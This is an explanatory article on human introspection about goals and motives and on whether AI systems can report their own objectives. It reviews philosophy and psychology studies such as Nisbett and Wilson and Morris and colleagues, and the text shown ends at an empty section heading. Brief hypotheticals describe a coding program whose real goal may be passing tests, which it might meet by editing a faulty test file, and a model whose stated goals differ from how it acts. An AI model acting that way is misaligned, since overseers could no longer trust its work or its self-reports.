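# Human introspection on goals, and whether AI systems can report their own objectives

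## What it means to know and report a goal

People who oversee AI systems would like to ask a system what it is trying to achieve and rely on the answer. Asking takes almost no effort and addresses the system's goal directly, while observing behaviour covers only the situations that have already come up. People routinely ask each other such questions, as when an employer asks an applicant what she wants from the job or a doctor asks a patient what he hopes an operation will do for him.

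Asking about a goal works only if whoever answers knows the goal and reports it. People can fail to do either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have held that knowledge of one's own mind differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, though they agree on little about how. For nearly half a century, psychologists have collected cases in which people sincerely but wrongly explain their own choices. More recently, researchers have begun to ask similar questions of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

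### Goals, motives and preferences

A goal is a state of affairs that a person or system tends to bring about and that explains its choices across situations. Writers on AI often call this an "objective". A final goal is one that an agent holds for its own sake. Someone who saves every month for a deposit on a house has the deposit as a goal, but not as a final goal, because the deposit is for buying the house. The distinction matters to an overseer because a truthful answer can leave out the final goal. A program that writes software may be correct when it reports "I am trying to pass the tests", but the overseer still does not know whether passing them is a means to working code or the program's final goal. A preference is a ranking of some options above others. A taste for window seats need not serve any goal, but a large enough set of preferences is evidence of one.

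A motive is a goal or want that helped cause a particular action, whether or not the agent would name it. In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, the philosopher Hubacher Haerle distinguishes this sense from the one in detective stories, where the gardener can have a motive for the murder even though the butler did it. The gardener's motive would have made sense of the killing if he had carried it out. A person who knows her motive in the first sense knows what moved her to act, even if it was not a good reason. The question "Why did you choose this?" is similarly ambiguous because it can ask for a justification or a cause, and an answer that justifies the choice well may still be wrong about what caused it.

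An agent's stated goals, the goals its choices reveal and the goals it would endorse on reflection can all differ. Suppose a man tells his family he wants to retire but signs up for every two-year project he is offered. If he thought it through, he would conclude that he ought to work two days a week. On the definition above, his goal is whatever best explains his choices over many situations, so the projects he accepts are better evidence of it than what he tells his family.

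Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a harder case in which Katherine, a young mother, is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She can ask what she should pursue, all things considered, or simply what she wants. Lawlor thinks she answers the second question by inference. Katherine notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy at an acquaintance's pregnancy, and she tries out the sentence "I want another child" to see whether it sticks. Richard Moran, whose rival account Lawlor criticises, holds that a rational person ordinarily answers by making up her mind. Someone asked whether she fears unemployment, for example, considers whether unemployment deserves fear, and her verdict is the attitude she reports. On this view, answering the question partly creates the attitude it asks about. Lawlor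 objects that this fits badly with Katherine's experience of searching, because she feels that there is already a fact to discover.

Both probably happen in people, but they differ in value to an overseer. A person who makes up her mind and then acts on it has given a usable answer. But an AI system could give an admirable answer about what is worth pursuing without that answer affecting what it does next.

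### How an agent arrives at an answer

Introspection means forming a self-report from the internal state it describes, using access that outside observers lack. Philosophers usually add further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists the requirements that the process concern only the thinker's own mental states, and only current or very recent ones. Many philosophers also require it to detect, fairly directly and with some effort, a state that already existed.

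The time limit on introspection is hard to apply to goals. A person can perhaps introspect a craving, but a wish to be a good father persists even during sleep and is not an episode that anyone can observe as it happens. Christopher Hill accordingly argues that judgments about enduring desires depend on complex searches of long-term memory. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have proposed a much simpler account. In their model, the mind stores a desire as a representation, such as "my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday", and a monitoring mechanism copies it, adds "I desire that" to the front and stores the result as a belief. Alvin Goldman objected that a state counts as a desire because of its pattern of causes and effects, which a simple copier could not detect, and that the model leaves unclear how people can tell how strongly they want something. Strength matters a good deal in AI oversight,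 where the usual worry is which goal a system will act on when its goals conflict.

The alternative to introspection is self-inference, which means working out one's own goals as an observer would, from one's behaviour or from general theories about what people or machines want. Suppose a colleague asks Maya what she wants for dinner and she answers "Thai food". She may have noticed a craving when she thought of green curry. She may instead have recalled that she keeps driving across town to the same Thai restaurant, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of learning one's tastes from one's behaviour. Or she may have reasoned that it is cold, she has worked late, and people in her position want something hot and spicy. All three routes lead to the same correct answer. Her colleague cannot tell from it which route she took, so a correct self-report alone is not evidence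 of introspection.

A person can also use a general theory while hardly feeling that she is theorising. She may go straight from thinking that it would be good to go home now to "I want to go home now", relying on a rule that she normally wants what is good. The rule works well enough except when what she wants differs from what is good, which is when an overseer most needs an accurate report.

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning both that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people get it by a method nobody else can use on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* notes that a person does not normally need to watch her own behaviour to find out whether she is happy. A narrower definition is more useful for measurement. An agent has privileged access to its goal if its reports are more accurate than those of an observer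 with the same outside evidence. The definition requires the same evidence because of Gilbert Ryle's 1949 suggestion that people know themselves better than others do mainly by always being present to watch. Maya's advantage over her colleague may come only from having been in the car every time. Experiments on people and on models test for an advantage beyond this by giving an observer the same record and comparing the two sets of answers.

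### Accuracy and sincerity

A report is accurate if it matches the goal and sincere if it matches what the speaker believes about the goal. Kate, for example, wants to live in the city. In an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, she has a false belief about her desires because she took another person's word for them. Suppose she believes she wants to live in the country. The table shows the other possibilities.

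| | Kate believes what she says | Kate does not believe what she says |
|---|---|---|
| **The report matches her goal** | Accurate and sincere: she knows that she wants the city and says so. | A lie that happens to be true: she thinks she wants the country, and says "the city" to please her husband. |
| **The report does not match her goal** | Mistaken but sincere: she thinks she wants the country and says so. | Knowing concealment: she knows that she wants the city and says "the country". |

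Psychologists call a sincere but mistaken explanation of one's own behaviour confabulation. An overseer who hears Kate say "the country" cannot tell from her words alone whether she is confused or hiding her goal, and the two problems need different remedies. Rewarding her for honesty would not correct her confusion, and understanding her own wishes better would not stop her from lying about them. Asking whether an AI system's report is sincere assumes that the system has something like a belief about its objective, distinct from the sentence it produces. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has such a belief.

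Even an accurate and sincere report can fall short of knowledge. For a belief about a motive to count as knowledge, Hubacher Haerle requires that it identify a real cause of the action, and not just by luck. A model might answer "I want to be helpful" whatever goals its training gave it. That answer would be true of some versions of the model and false of others, so it wouldn't help an overseer tell which version is running. To find out whether reports track goals, researchers have to vary the goals and see whether the reports change with them.

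### Scoring a report

All of this assumes that someone can find out what the goal is without asking. Goldman calls the general difficulty of checking introspection independently the problem of calibration. The problem is severe for sensations. A brain scan can identify pain only because someone first matched scans to what people said they felt, so the check on introspection relies on introspection. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel once carefully reviewed the results of a study of introspective reports together and still disagreed about how reliable such reports are.

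Goals are easier, because they show up in what an agent does. But every independent measure of them brings errors of its own.

The most direct measure is to fit a formula to choices. A researcher shows someone many pairs of flats, records which she picks, and estimates the weights *a* and *b* in a rule such as

value = *a* × (rent saved) + *b* × (minutes of commuting saved).

A researcher can estimate how much a person cares about rent and commuting by assuming a rule for how she chooses between flats and fitting it to her choices. If she then says that her commute matters more to her than the rent, the researcher can compare her statement with the estimates, once both features are on a common scale. But the estimates depend on the assumed rule. If every flat near her office is also in a fashionable district, the researcher cannot tell from her choices whether she dislikes commuting or likes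 fashionable districts. False beliefs also distort the estimates, because someone who wrongly thinks the tram is slow will choose as if she disliked the neighbourhoods it serves. When the stated and fitted weights disagree, the error may therefore be in either her self-report or the formula.

Psychologists who study lasting motives often ask people to write stories about ambiguous pictures, and trained readers then count themes such as achievement or closeness to others. The measure is designed not to depend on what people believe about their own motives. But readers can disagree about what counts as a theme, the same person may write differently on another day, and a theme that fills someone's stories may not drive what she does at work.

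Researchers can implant a goal in an AI system, which they cannot do with people. They train a preference, policy or objective into a model and then ask the model about it. Training can produce a weaker goal than the one they intended, or a similar goal that fits the same examples, so they still have to check the model's behaviour to see what it learned. They also have to keep descriptions of the goal out of the training examples, or the model may simply repeat them.

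There may also be no single right answer to why someone acted. Hubacher Haerle argues against "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that every action has exactly one real cause. He borrows an example from the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which a customer orders a chicken sandwich because it is tasty and a little healthier than a burger. Without her noticing, an encounter earlier that day had put body weight on her mind. Hubacher Haerle thinks she knows her motive but not what prompted it. That seems right for ordinary life, where nobody expects a full causal history. It is too lenient for oversight, where the fear is that a system will name a minor cause and omit the main one. He considers requiring that the named motive be a *relevant* cause, but is not convinced. Asking how much each consideration counted is a better test than asking for "the" reason, because the answer then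 has to get the proportions right.

### What it means to say that a system has a goal

When an observer infers a goal from behaviour, "the system has goal X" is a claim about dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a desire for lemonade as partly a disposition to go to the refrigerator when one believes there is lemonade in it. Similarly, saying that an AI system has goal X predicts that it will tend to do what leads to X, given the information it has, across a range of situations, including some that nobody has tried. Further behaviour can refute this prediction. The claim doesn't imply that the system feels anything, and it leaves open whether some part of the system represents X.

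The program that writes software might have the goal of producing working code or the goal of passing the tests. As long as the tests are sound, both goals would lead to the same behavior. They would lead to different behavior if a test were faulty and the program were allowed to edit the test file. Until someone tries such a case, anyone who confidently ascribes either goal to the program is going beyond the evidence.

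The dispositional reading also makes self-report more puzzling. In 1989 Paul Boghossian asked how anyone could have privileged access to a state that consists partly in its relations to other things. Looking inward would reveal the state but not the relations, any observer can use inference, and a report based on nothing could hardly be privileged. Some philosophers reply that a person can recognise her desire without identifying the relations that make it one, much as people recognise coins without knowing where they were minted. Others, including Lawlor, accept that self-knowledge rests on inference but argue that it can still be privileged, since Katherine draws on imaginings and feelings that nobody else can observe. The second reply applies more readily to machines, because it turns the puzzle into the practical question of whether a system has evidence about itself that outsiders lack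 and uses that evidence in its reports.

### How language models are trained

Language models differ from people in how they acquire goals and learn to talk about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of training, which starts from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that often runs to trillions of tokens. People wrote most of that text, and it includes a great many explanations of what they want and why. A model therefore comes out of pretraining with many general theories of what people want, and with stories about what machines want.

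Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, which can teach it to follow instructions or keep to a persona. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for its output. In the version that uses human feedback, people judge answers, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments and supplies the score. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether the solution is correct. Each of these stages can change both what the model tends to bring about and how it describes itself, and the two changes may not agree.

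Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This improves results. In an early experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, prompts with worked examples raised accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 16 to 47 per cent. The written reasoning is useful evidence for an overseer, but it is also output from the same model and may be inaccurate. It also makes introspection harder to distinguish from self-inference, because a model that reads back its own reasoning is partly in the position of an observer.

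A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software puts it back into the prompt. Training changes the parameters but normally leaves the model no record of which examples changed them or what the developers were trying to achieve. Developers can supply this information later, in the prompt or in further training text. A model that repeats it is relying on testimony, as Kate did, and its report is only as good as the developers' understanding of what their training produced.

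## Do people know why they made a particular choice?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their view, people who are asked for a reason look for a cause that would plausibly produce such a choice, and they take most of their ideas about what is plausible from their shared culture. For example, someone who has just rented a flat can usually say why she took it, but she is guessing, even if she has no sense of doing so.

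Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking himself why people generally enjoy parties, deciding that it's because of the company, and then checking only that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer could well be right, but a stranger could have reached it the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to and what she feels, and that she knows more than observers do about her evaluations and plans. She may also know whether she was pursuing a particular intention. But they thought she cannot observe the process by which all this led to a choice. So even these sceptics left room for people to know their goals, though they doubted that people know which goals and circumstances produced a given action.

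### The word pairs and the stockings

In one of their experiments, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. The researchers had picked eight of the pairs to bring particular answers to mind later. For instance, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say Tide when later asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Those who had named Tide said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason.

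When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson found this unconvincing. For each expected answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number actually influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words no students reported an influence, while for others far more reported one than the researchers estimated had been influenced.

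The students as a group left out a real cause, but the study also can't show that any particular student confabulated. If 20 per cent say Tide after learning the pair and 10 per cent say it without learning the pair, about half of the students who said Tide after learning it would have said it anyway. A student who attributes his answer to his mother's laundry may therefore be correct, and there is no way to tell which students are.

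In the stockings experiment, researchers told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey and asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, possibly because shoppers like to look at everything before they choose. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. This is the cleaner of the two demonstrations, because a shopper who says that her pair has a better knit is wrong about the stockings, regardless of how she chose it.

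Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They added that their own predictions of those influences were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### The comparison with observers

To argue that explanations come from shared theories, Nisbett and Wilson needed to show that outsiders would give the same explanations, not only that the explanations were mistaken. The main evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected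 to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw a file answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

The true effect of a detail was the difference in average rating between readers who saw it and readers who did not. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

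| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades are supposed to count, but the observers were just as accurate, at 0.98. Neither group was at all accurate on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer given only a general description of the situation.

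That standard is still in use, but the experiment has a serious weakness. Its correlations compare group averages over five details, and averages hide whether each reader knew what had influenced her. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less, and every reader knew which way it had affected her. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero, so an observer who predicted zero would do as well as the readers. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so nobody could work out how the coffee had affected any one woman's judgment.

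### What the critics said

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers had access to their own processes. They advised psychologists to study when people have such access instead of asking whether they do.

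Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon emphasized one of those conditions, arguing that people can report what they are attending to while they work on a task, so it is useful to have them think aloud. People who are asked "why" afterwards may never have attended to the reason, and then they can only infer an answer. The word-pair study seems to be an example, since a student naming a detergent had no reason to be thinking about the moon. Peter White, who reviewed the debate in 1988, distinguished access from accuracy. For example, a person can notice her reasons but forget them before anyone asks.

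*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) revisits the stockings case, arguing mainly that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper may have compared the pairs for sheerness and found the last one sheerest. If she says so, she describes the process correctly, even though she doesn't know that the order of the pairs affected how they looked to her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but her answer still leaves out an influence that other people may need to know about. For example, a company that wants to know whether its managers favour the last candidate they interview won't find out by asking them how they decided.

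Wilson later withdrew the strongest claim. In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, he accepted that the 1977 argument was wrong about responses that people produce consciously, but still held that people must infer the causes of responses that arise unconsciously. *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) says that people lack "full access" to their mental processes, which few psychologists would dispute.

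### Measuring what a person weighs

Nisbett and Wilson outlined a better test in their 1977 paper. They noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how heavily they weighted different pieces of information in their professional judgments, but suspected that these experts were reciting rules from their training. To check, they suggested comparing, for example, a stockbroker's report of how he makes decisions with his beliefs about how another stockbroker does.

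Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a test of this kind on ordinary choices. Their five online studies had 1,144 participants in the United States. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices, either between two imaginary homes to rent or between two real films. Those choosing films would later have to watch one of the trailers. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. A hundred choices are enough to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, which removes the problem with averages.

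A small example with three attributes shows how the comparison works. Nadia is choosing between homes that differ in size, kitchen and quiet, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and home B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. She picks B. Suppose first that her weights are 0.8 for size, 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.5 for quiet. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives

value of A = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.88

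value of B = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.83

If she cared less about quiet, with a weight of 0.2, A would be worth 0.82 and B only 0.62. The model allows for some inconsistency by turning the difference in value into a probability:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c* × (value of B − value of A)))

Here *c* stands for how consistently she follows her values. With *c* at 4, Nadia would choose B 45 per cent of the time under the first set of weights and 31 per cent under the second. Her choice of B is therefore weak evidence for the first set. The fitting procedure compares sets of weights in this way across all her choices and finds the set that best explains them together.

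Suppose it settles on the first set. Nadia then reports her weights, and a stranger who has watched all her choices reports what he thinks they were.

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet | Correlation with fitted weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | | |
| Nadia's report | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Observer's report | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

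The correlation measures whether a report has the right pattern, but not whether its overall level is right. If Nadia had reported half of every fitted weight, her correlation would be 1, but her average error would be 0.25. Morris and colleagues therefore calculated both.

They also allowed for the many people who do not weigh and add at all. Some people decide on a single attribute. Others treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Combinations of these shortcuts, together with full weighing and adding, give six possible methods. The researchers estimated which method each person had used and asked participants whether they had used each shortcut. Only 40 per cent had used full weighing and adding, although earlier studies of self-insight had assumed that everybody did. In those studies, an accurate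 report of a shortcut would have counted as a mistake.

### How accurate people were

The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. On a scale from −1 to 1, reports were off by an average of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21. People were worse at naming their method. In the two home studies, 35 and 36 per cent got it entirely right, and 47 per cent did for films, compared with one in six expected by chance. Even people with perfect self-knowledge would have scored below 100 per cent, because the fitting procedure correctly identified the shortcuts of only 80 to 90 per cent of the simulated decision-makers used to check it.

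In the other two studies, each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and clicked the same buttons. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. Participants' own reports explained about twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' reports did for homes, and about five times as much for films. Participants also named the correct method more often. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, they were aware of a good deal of how they had chosen.

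The correlation was higher than decision scientists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them and asked them to predict the results. Their average guess for the correlation was 0.44, and senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. Only three of the experts predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. The experts underestimated how well people know what they care about, but their average guess for how many would name the right method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

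### How far the result reaches

The correlations are high partly because some people used only one attribute. Most of them could name it, which was enough for a perfect correlation. They made up about half of the participants in the home studies and 15 per cent in the film study. Without them, the average correlations fall to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so most of the accuracy remains. When the analysis covers only each person's three most important attributes, the correlations stay high for homes, at 0.71 and 0.80, but drop to 0.42 for films. People who weigh several attributes still know roughly how they do it, and they know it better for homes than for films.

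Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Nisbett and Wilson gave their participants no such instruction. The 2025 study therefore shows what people can report when they are watching themselves, and we shouldn't expect the same from someone who chose in a hurry last month. The format also helped, because the table of nine labelled attributes gave participants the words for their answers. Someone choosing a real flat has no such list, and may also be influenced by things like the smell or the landlord.

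Memories of earlier choices could explain part of people's advantage over observers, as with Maya and her trips to the Thai restaurant. But the researchers found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and that observers who were demographically similar to their participant were no more accurate about him. Both results count against the explanation, but neither rules it out, because demographic similarity is a poor substitute for knowing someone's history.

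The observers' failure also reflects the limits of human observers. A statistical program can recover the fitted weights from the choices alone, and by construction it is never wrong. Participants did better than other people who watched, which is enough to show that they drew on something besides the shared record. It does not show that asking people works better than modelling their choices. A model may be more useful where an overseer can collect a hundred clean choices, and self-report is most useful when the choices are too few or too varied to fit a model.

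Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. They tested participants' attention and reasoning, and gave them questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how much insight they think they have. None of these measures predicted accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### A second method and a lower number

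*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a different method to compare the weights people reported with the weights fitted to their choices. The analysis used only 14 choices from each participant, each among three options with six attributes. Because this was so few, the statistical model also used the rest of the sample's choices to estimate each person's weights. In one study, 825 people chose among jobs, homes, colleges or people to date. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was about 0.5 in all four areas. In a further study of pop songs, it was 0.39.

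These numbers are not comparable with those for homes in Morris and colleagues, though they look much worse. Morris and colleagues tested whether the attributes each person ranked high were the ones that moved her, while Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether people who cared more about a given attribute than others also said they did. Cash and Oppenheimer's method is also noisier. When they simulated participants who followed their stated weights perfectly, the correlation reached only 0.59 to 0.65, so real participants, at about 0.5, were not far below the ceiling. The shortfall is clearer in how often a person's stated and fitted weights pointed to different options, which happened in 14 to 17 per cent of decisions for real participants and 6 to 7 per cent for simulated ones.

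The study had no observers, so it cannot separate introspection from self-inference. But it is evidence against one explanation that Nisbett and Wilson favoured, that people explain their choices using shared theories. The correlation for each attribute depends entirely on differences between people, so a theory that everybody shares, such as that commuting matters more than the size of the garden, could not produce it. Participants must have known something specific to themselves, even if they learned it by noticing what they picked.

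Self-knowledge of this kind may also have practical value. In the song study, people chose one of three songs from a description and then listened to all three. Only 40 per cent had chosen the song they enjoyed most. Among the rest, those whose reported weights were further from their fitted ones tended to miss out on more enjoyment. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.22. Cash and Oppenheimer had not planned to limit the analysis to people who chose badly, but the link held when they included everyone. Researchers have since applied the same comparison of fitted and reported weights to language models.

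### Whether introspection can improve with training

If neither intelligence nor self-image explains why people differ so much in accuracy, the reason may be where they direct their attention. Adam Morris proposed this in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper that first circulated in 2023. The title refers to an experiment in which viewers counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Morris suggests that people can miss events in their own minds in the same way, and that training could teach them to look for these events.

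Morris and colleagues cite psychotherapy as a reason to take the idea seriously. Several successful treatments teach patients to notice their thoughts as they occur, and many clinicians believe this is partly why they work. But a patient can get better without becoming more accurate about the causes of her choices, so the comparison is suggestive at most. A direct test would be to guide some participants to attend inwardly while they choose, and see whether their reported weights move closer to the fitted ones. This would also help settle whether people reach their reports by introspection or from general theories about renters, since inward attention should not improve those theories. Nisbett and Wilson left this possibility open in 1977, writing that their studies did not cover people who had been alerted to their own thinking or coached in introspection.

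### When people know and when they do not

Most of the conflict between the two bodies of evidence arises because participants had to report different things. Morris and colleagues asked people, in the same session, about attributes of the options that they had read about, compared and cared about. Under those conditions people know fairly well what they weighed. In the sceptical experiments, participants were mostly asked about features of the situation that nobody would regard as a reason, such as an item's place on a table or a word from an earlier task. Similarly, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger in an emergency when there are other witnesses, but deny that the witnesses made any difference, however tactfully or bluntly they are asked. People are poor at detecting influences of this kind, and they offer a plausible reason instead.

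Both can be true of the same choice. Nadia may know that she cares most about size but not that she leans towards whichever home appears on the right. The 2025 study could not have detected that she was unaware of this bias, because Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80 per cent of the time, and never asked about position. These are sensible precautions for measuring weights, but they remove the position effect seen with the stockings from the experiment.

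Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would report the causes of their choices accurately when those causes are noticeable and plausible, and when there are few other plausible factors that had no effect. The newer evidence supports that prediction. It also shows that people can report at least the weights they gave to different features more accurately than an observer who has seen everything they did. The evidence doesn't cover choices that people would be ashamed to explain, where they may have a motive not to know their reasons or not to state them. Nor does it cover the motives that run through a person's life, which a hundred choices between imaginary homes can hardly reveal.

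An experiment could combine the two traditions by adding a hidden influence to a task that measures how much weight people give each attribute. Subtle visual cues are known to shift these weights, and Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether participants can report the shift. Participants couldn't work out its direction from common beliefs about how people choose, so accurate reports would be hard to explain without introspection. If participants couldn't report the shift, they would still know what they usually care about, but they would need someone else to tell them when something had interfered with it.

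## Do people know their lasting motives?

Lasting motives are harder to check than single choices. Suppose Ingrid says family matters most to her, but she has changed employers five times, always for a job her colleagues thought too hard. She may have wanted a challenge all along, or she may have needed the money. Nobody can rerun her career with different jobs on offer, so psychologists need another way to measure lasting motives.

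David McClelland, who led much of this research, concluded that people have two separate sets of motives. Implicit motives are lasting dispositions to find certain kinds of experience rewarding, and they operate without the person's awareness. Self-attributed motives are the ones people ascribe to themselves when asked. In this theory, implicit motives develop from emotional experiences before a child can speak, while self-attributed motives develop later, through language (Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2013, *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*).

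Most of the research concerns three motives. The achievement motive is a recurrent concern with surpassing a standard of excellence, the affiliation motive is a concern with friendly and stable relationships, and the power motive is a desire to influence other people. A person can have an implicit and a self-attributed version of each, and different things arouse the two versions. According to *The Interplay of Achievement Motive-Goal Incongruence and State and Trait Self-Control* (Schüler, Hofstetter and Wolff, 2019), a moderately difficult task with the promise of feedback arouses the implicit achievement motive. People consciously adopt achievement goals because their parents or coaches expect it, because there is prize money, or because they think of themselves as ambitious.

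McClelland expected implicit motives to predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, and self-attributed motives to predict deliberate choices. On this view, Ingrid might turn down a promotion for her family's sake when asked to decide, and still return to the hardest problem in the office every evening without planning to.

### Measuring motives with stories

Since the theory holds that people cannot report their implicit motives, researchers measure them with the Picture Story Exercise, in which people write stories about pictures of social situations. In two of the three samples that Rawolle and her co-authors analysed, participants wrote about six pictures: a ship's captain, a couple by a river, trapeze artists, women in a laboratory, a boxer and a nightclub. A trained scorer then counted the passages that expressed each motive. A passage saying that the boxer had trained for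 months to fight better than ever before would count towards achievement, and one saying that he wanted the crowd to fear him would count towards power.

The scoring rules come from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive and looked at how people's stories changed. Scorers qualify by agreeing closely with an expert on practice stories. The scorers in the 2013 study did not know the participants' gender or other scores, and the researchers adjusted for story length because longer stories contain more material to score.

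Even so, the scores rest on little material. In one sample, a participant's six stories contained an average of about five passages on achievement in total, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two or three sentences could therefore separate an average writer from one who seems strongly driven to achieve.

Self-attributed motives are simpler to measure. A common questionnaire has 16 true-or-false statements per motive, such as "I enjoy difficult work" for achievement and "The ability to be a leader is very important to me" for power. Rawolle and colleagues gave 309 people in the United States and Germany the picture exercise and a questionnaire, and asked them to name a personal goal for each motive and rate their commitment to it. The correlations between stories and questionnaires were almost exactly zero for all three motives. Questionnaire scores did correlate with self-reported commitment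 to the matching goals, at 0.31 for achievement, 0.26 for affiliation and 0.15 for power.

### What a correlation of 0.13 means

Other researchers had found closer agreement, and some had concluded that a questionnaire could replace the laborious story exercise. To check this, Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) collected 167 correlations from 56 samples with 6,151 people in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*. They left two samples out of the main analysis because the original researchers had reported their results selectively. The estimates in the table allow for differences in sample size and for measurement error. Shared variance is the square of the correlation.

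| Motive | Samples | Correlation between stories and self-reports | 95% confidence interval | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 54 | 0.130 | 0.077 to 0.183 | 1.7% |
| Achievement | 47 | 0.139 | 0.080 to 0.198 | 1.9% |
| Affiliation | 34 | 0.116 | 0.050 to 0.182 | 1.3% |
| Power | 20 | 0.038 | −0.055 to 0.131 | 0.1% |

A shared variance of 1.7 per cent means that differences in what people say about their motives account for only 1.7 per cent of the differences in their story scores. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, a guess that someone in the upper half on the questionnaire is also in the upper half on the stories would be right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

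Convention partly determines how small a correlation must be for two things to count as independent. Köllner and Schultheiss took their standard from a meta-analysis of impulsivity, in which questionnaires and laboratory tasks correlated at 0.097 and the researchers concluded that the two should not share a name. They thought that 0.24, the average correlation between self-reported attitudes and a reaction-time test of attitudes, was probably too high to count as independence. Their own figure lies between the two, closer to 0.097.

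The correlations in individual samples also varied widely around the average, from −0.21 to 0.61. Chance differences between samples explain only about 39 per cent of this variation, and the year of publication explains some of the rest. Older studies tended to report higher correlations, and by about 2000 the expected correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss think that early researchers wanted a cheap replacement for the stories and published mainly the results that supported one. If so, the average of 0.13 is too high. Once McClelland's theory had become standard, there could also have been a preference for publishing low correlations, although they doubt that journals would have rejected an interesting positive one.

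Self-reports matched the stories no better in older samples than in younger ones. But 47 of the 56 samples consisted of students, so this is weak evidence that people fail to learn their motives as they age.

### Whether people are wrong about themselves

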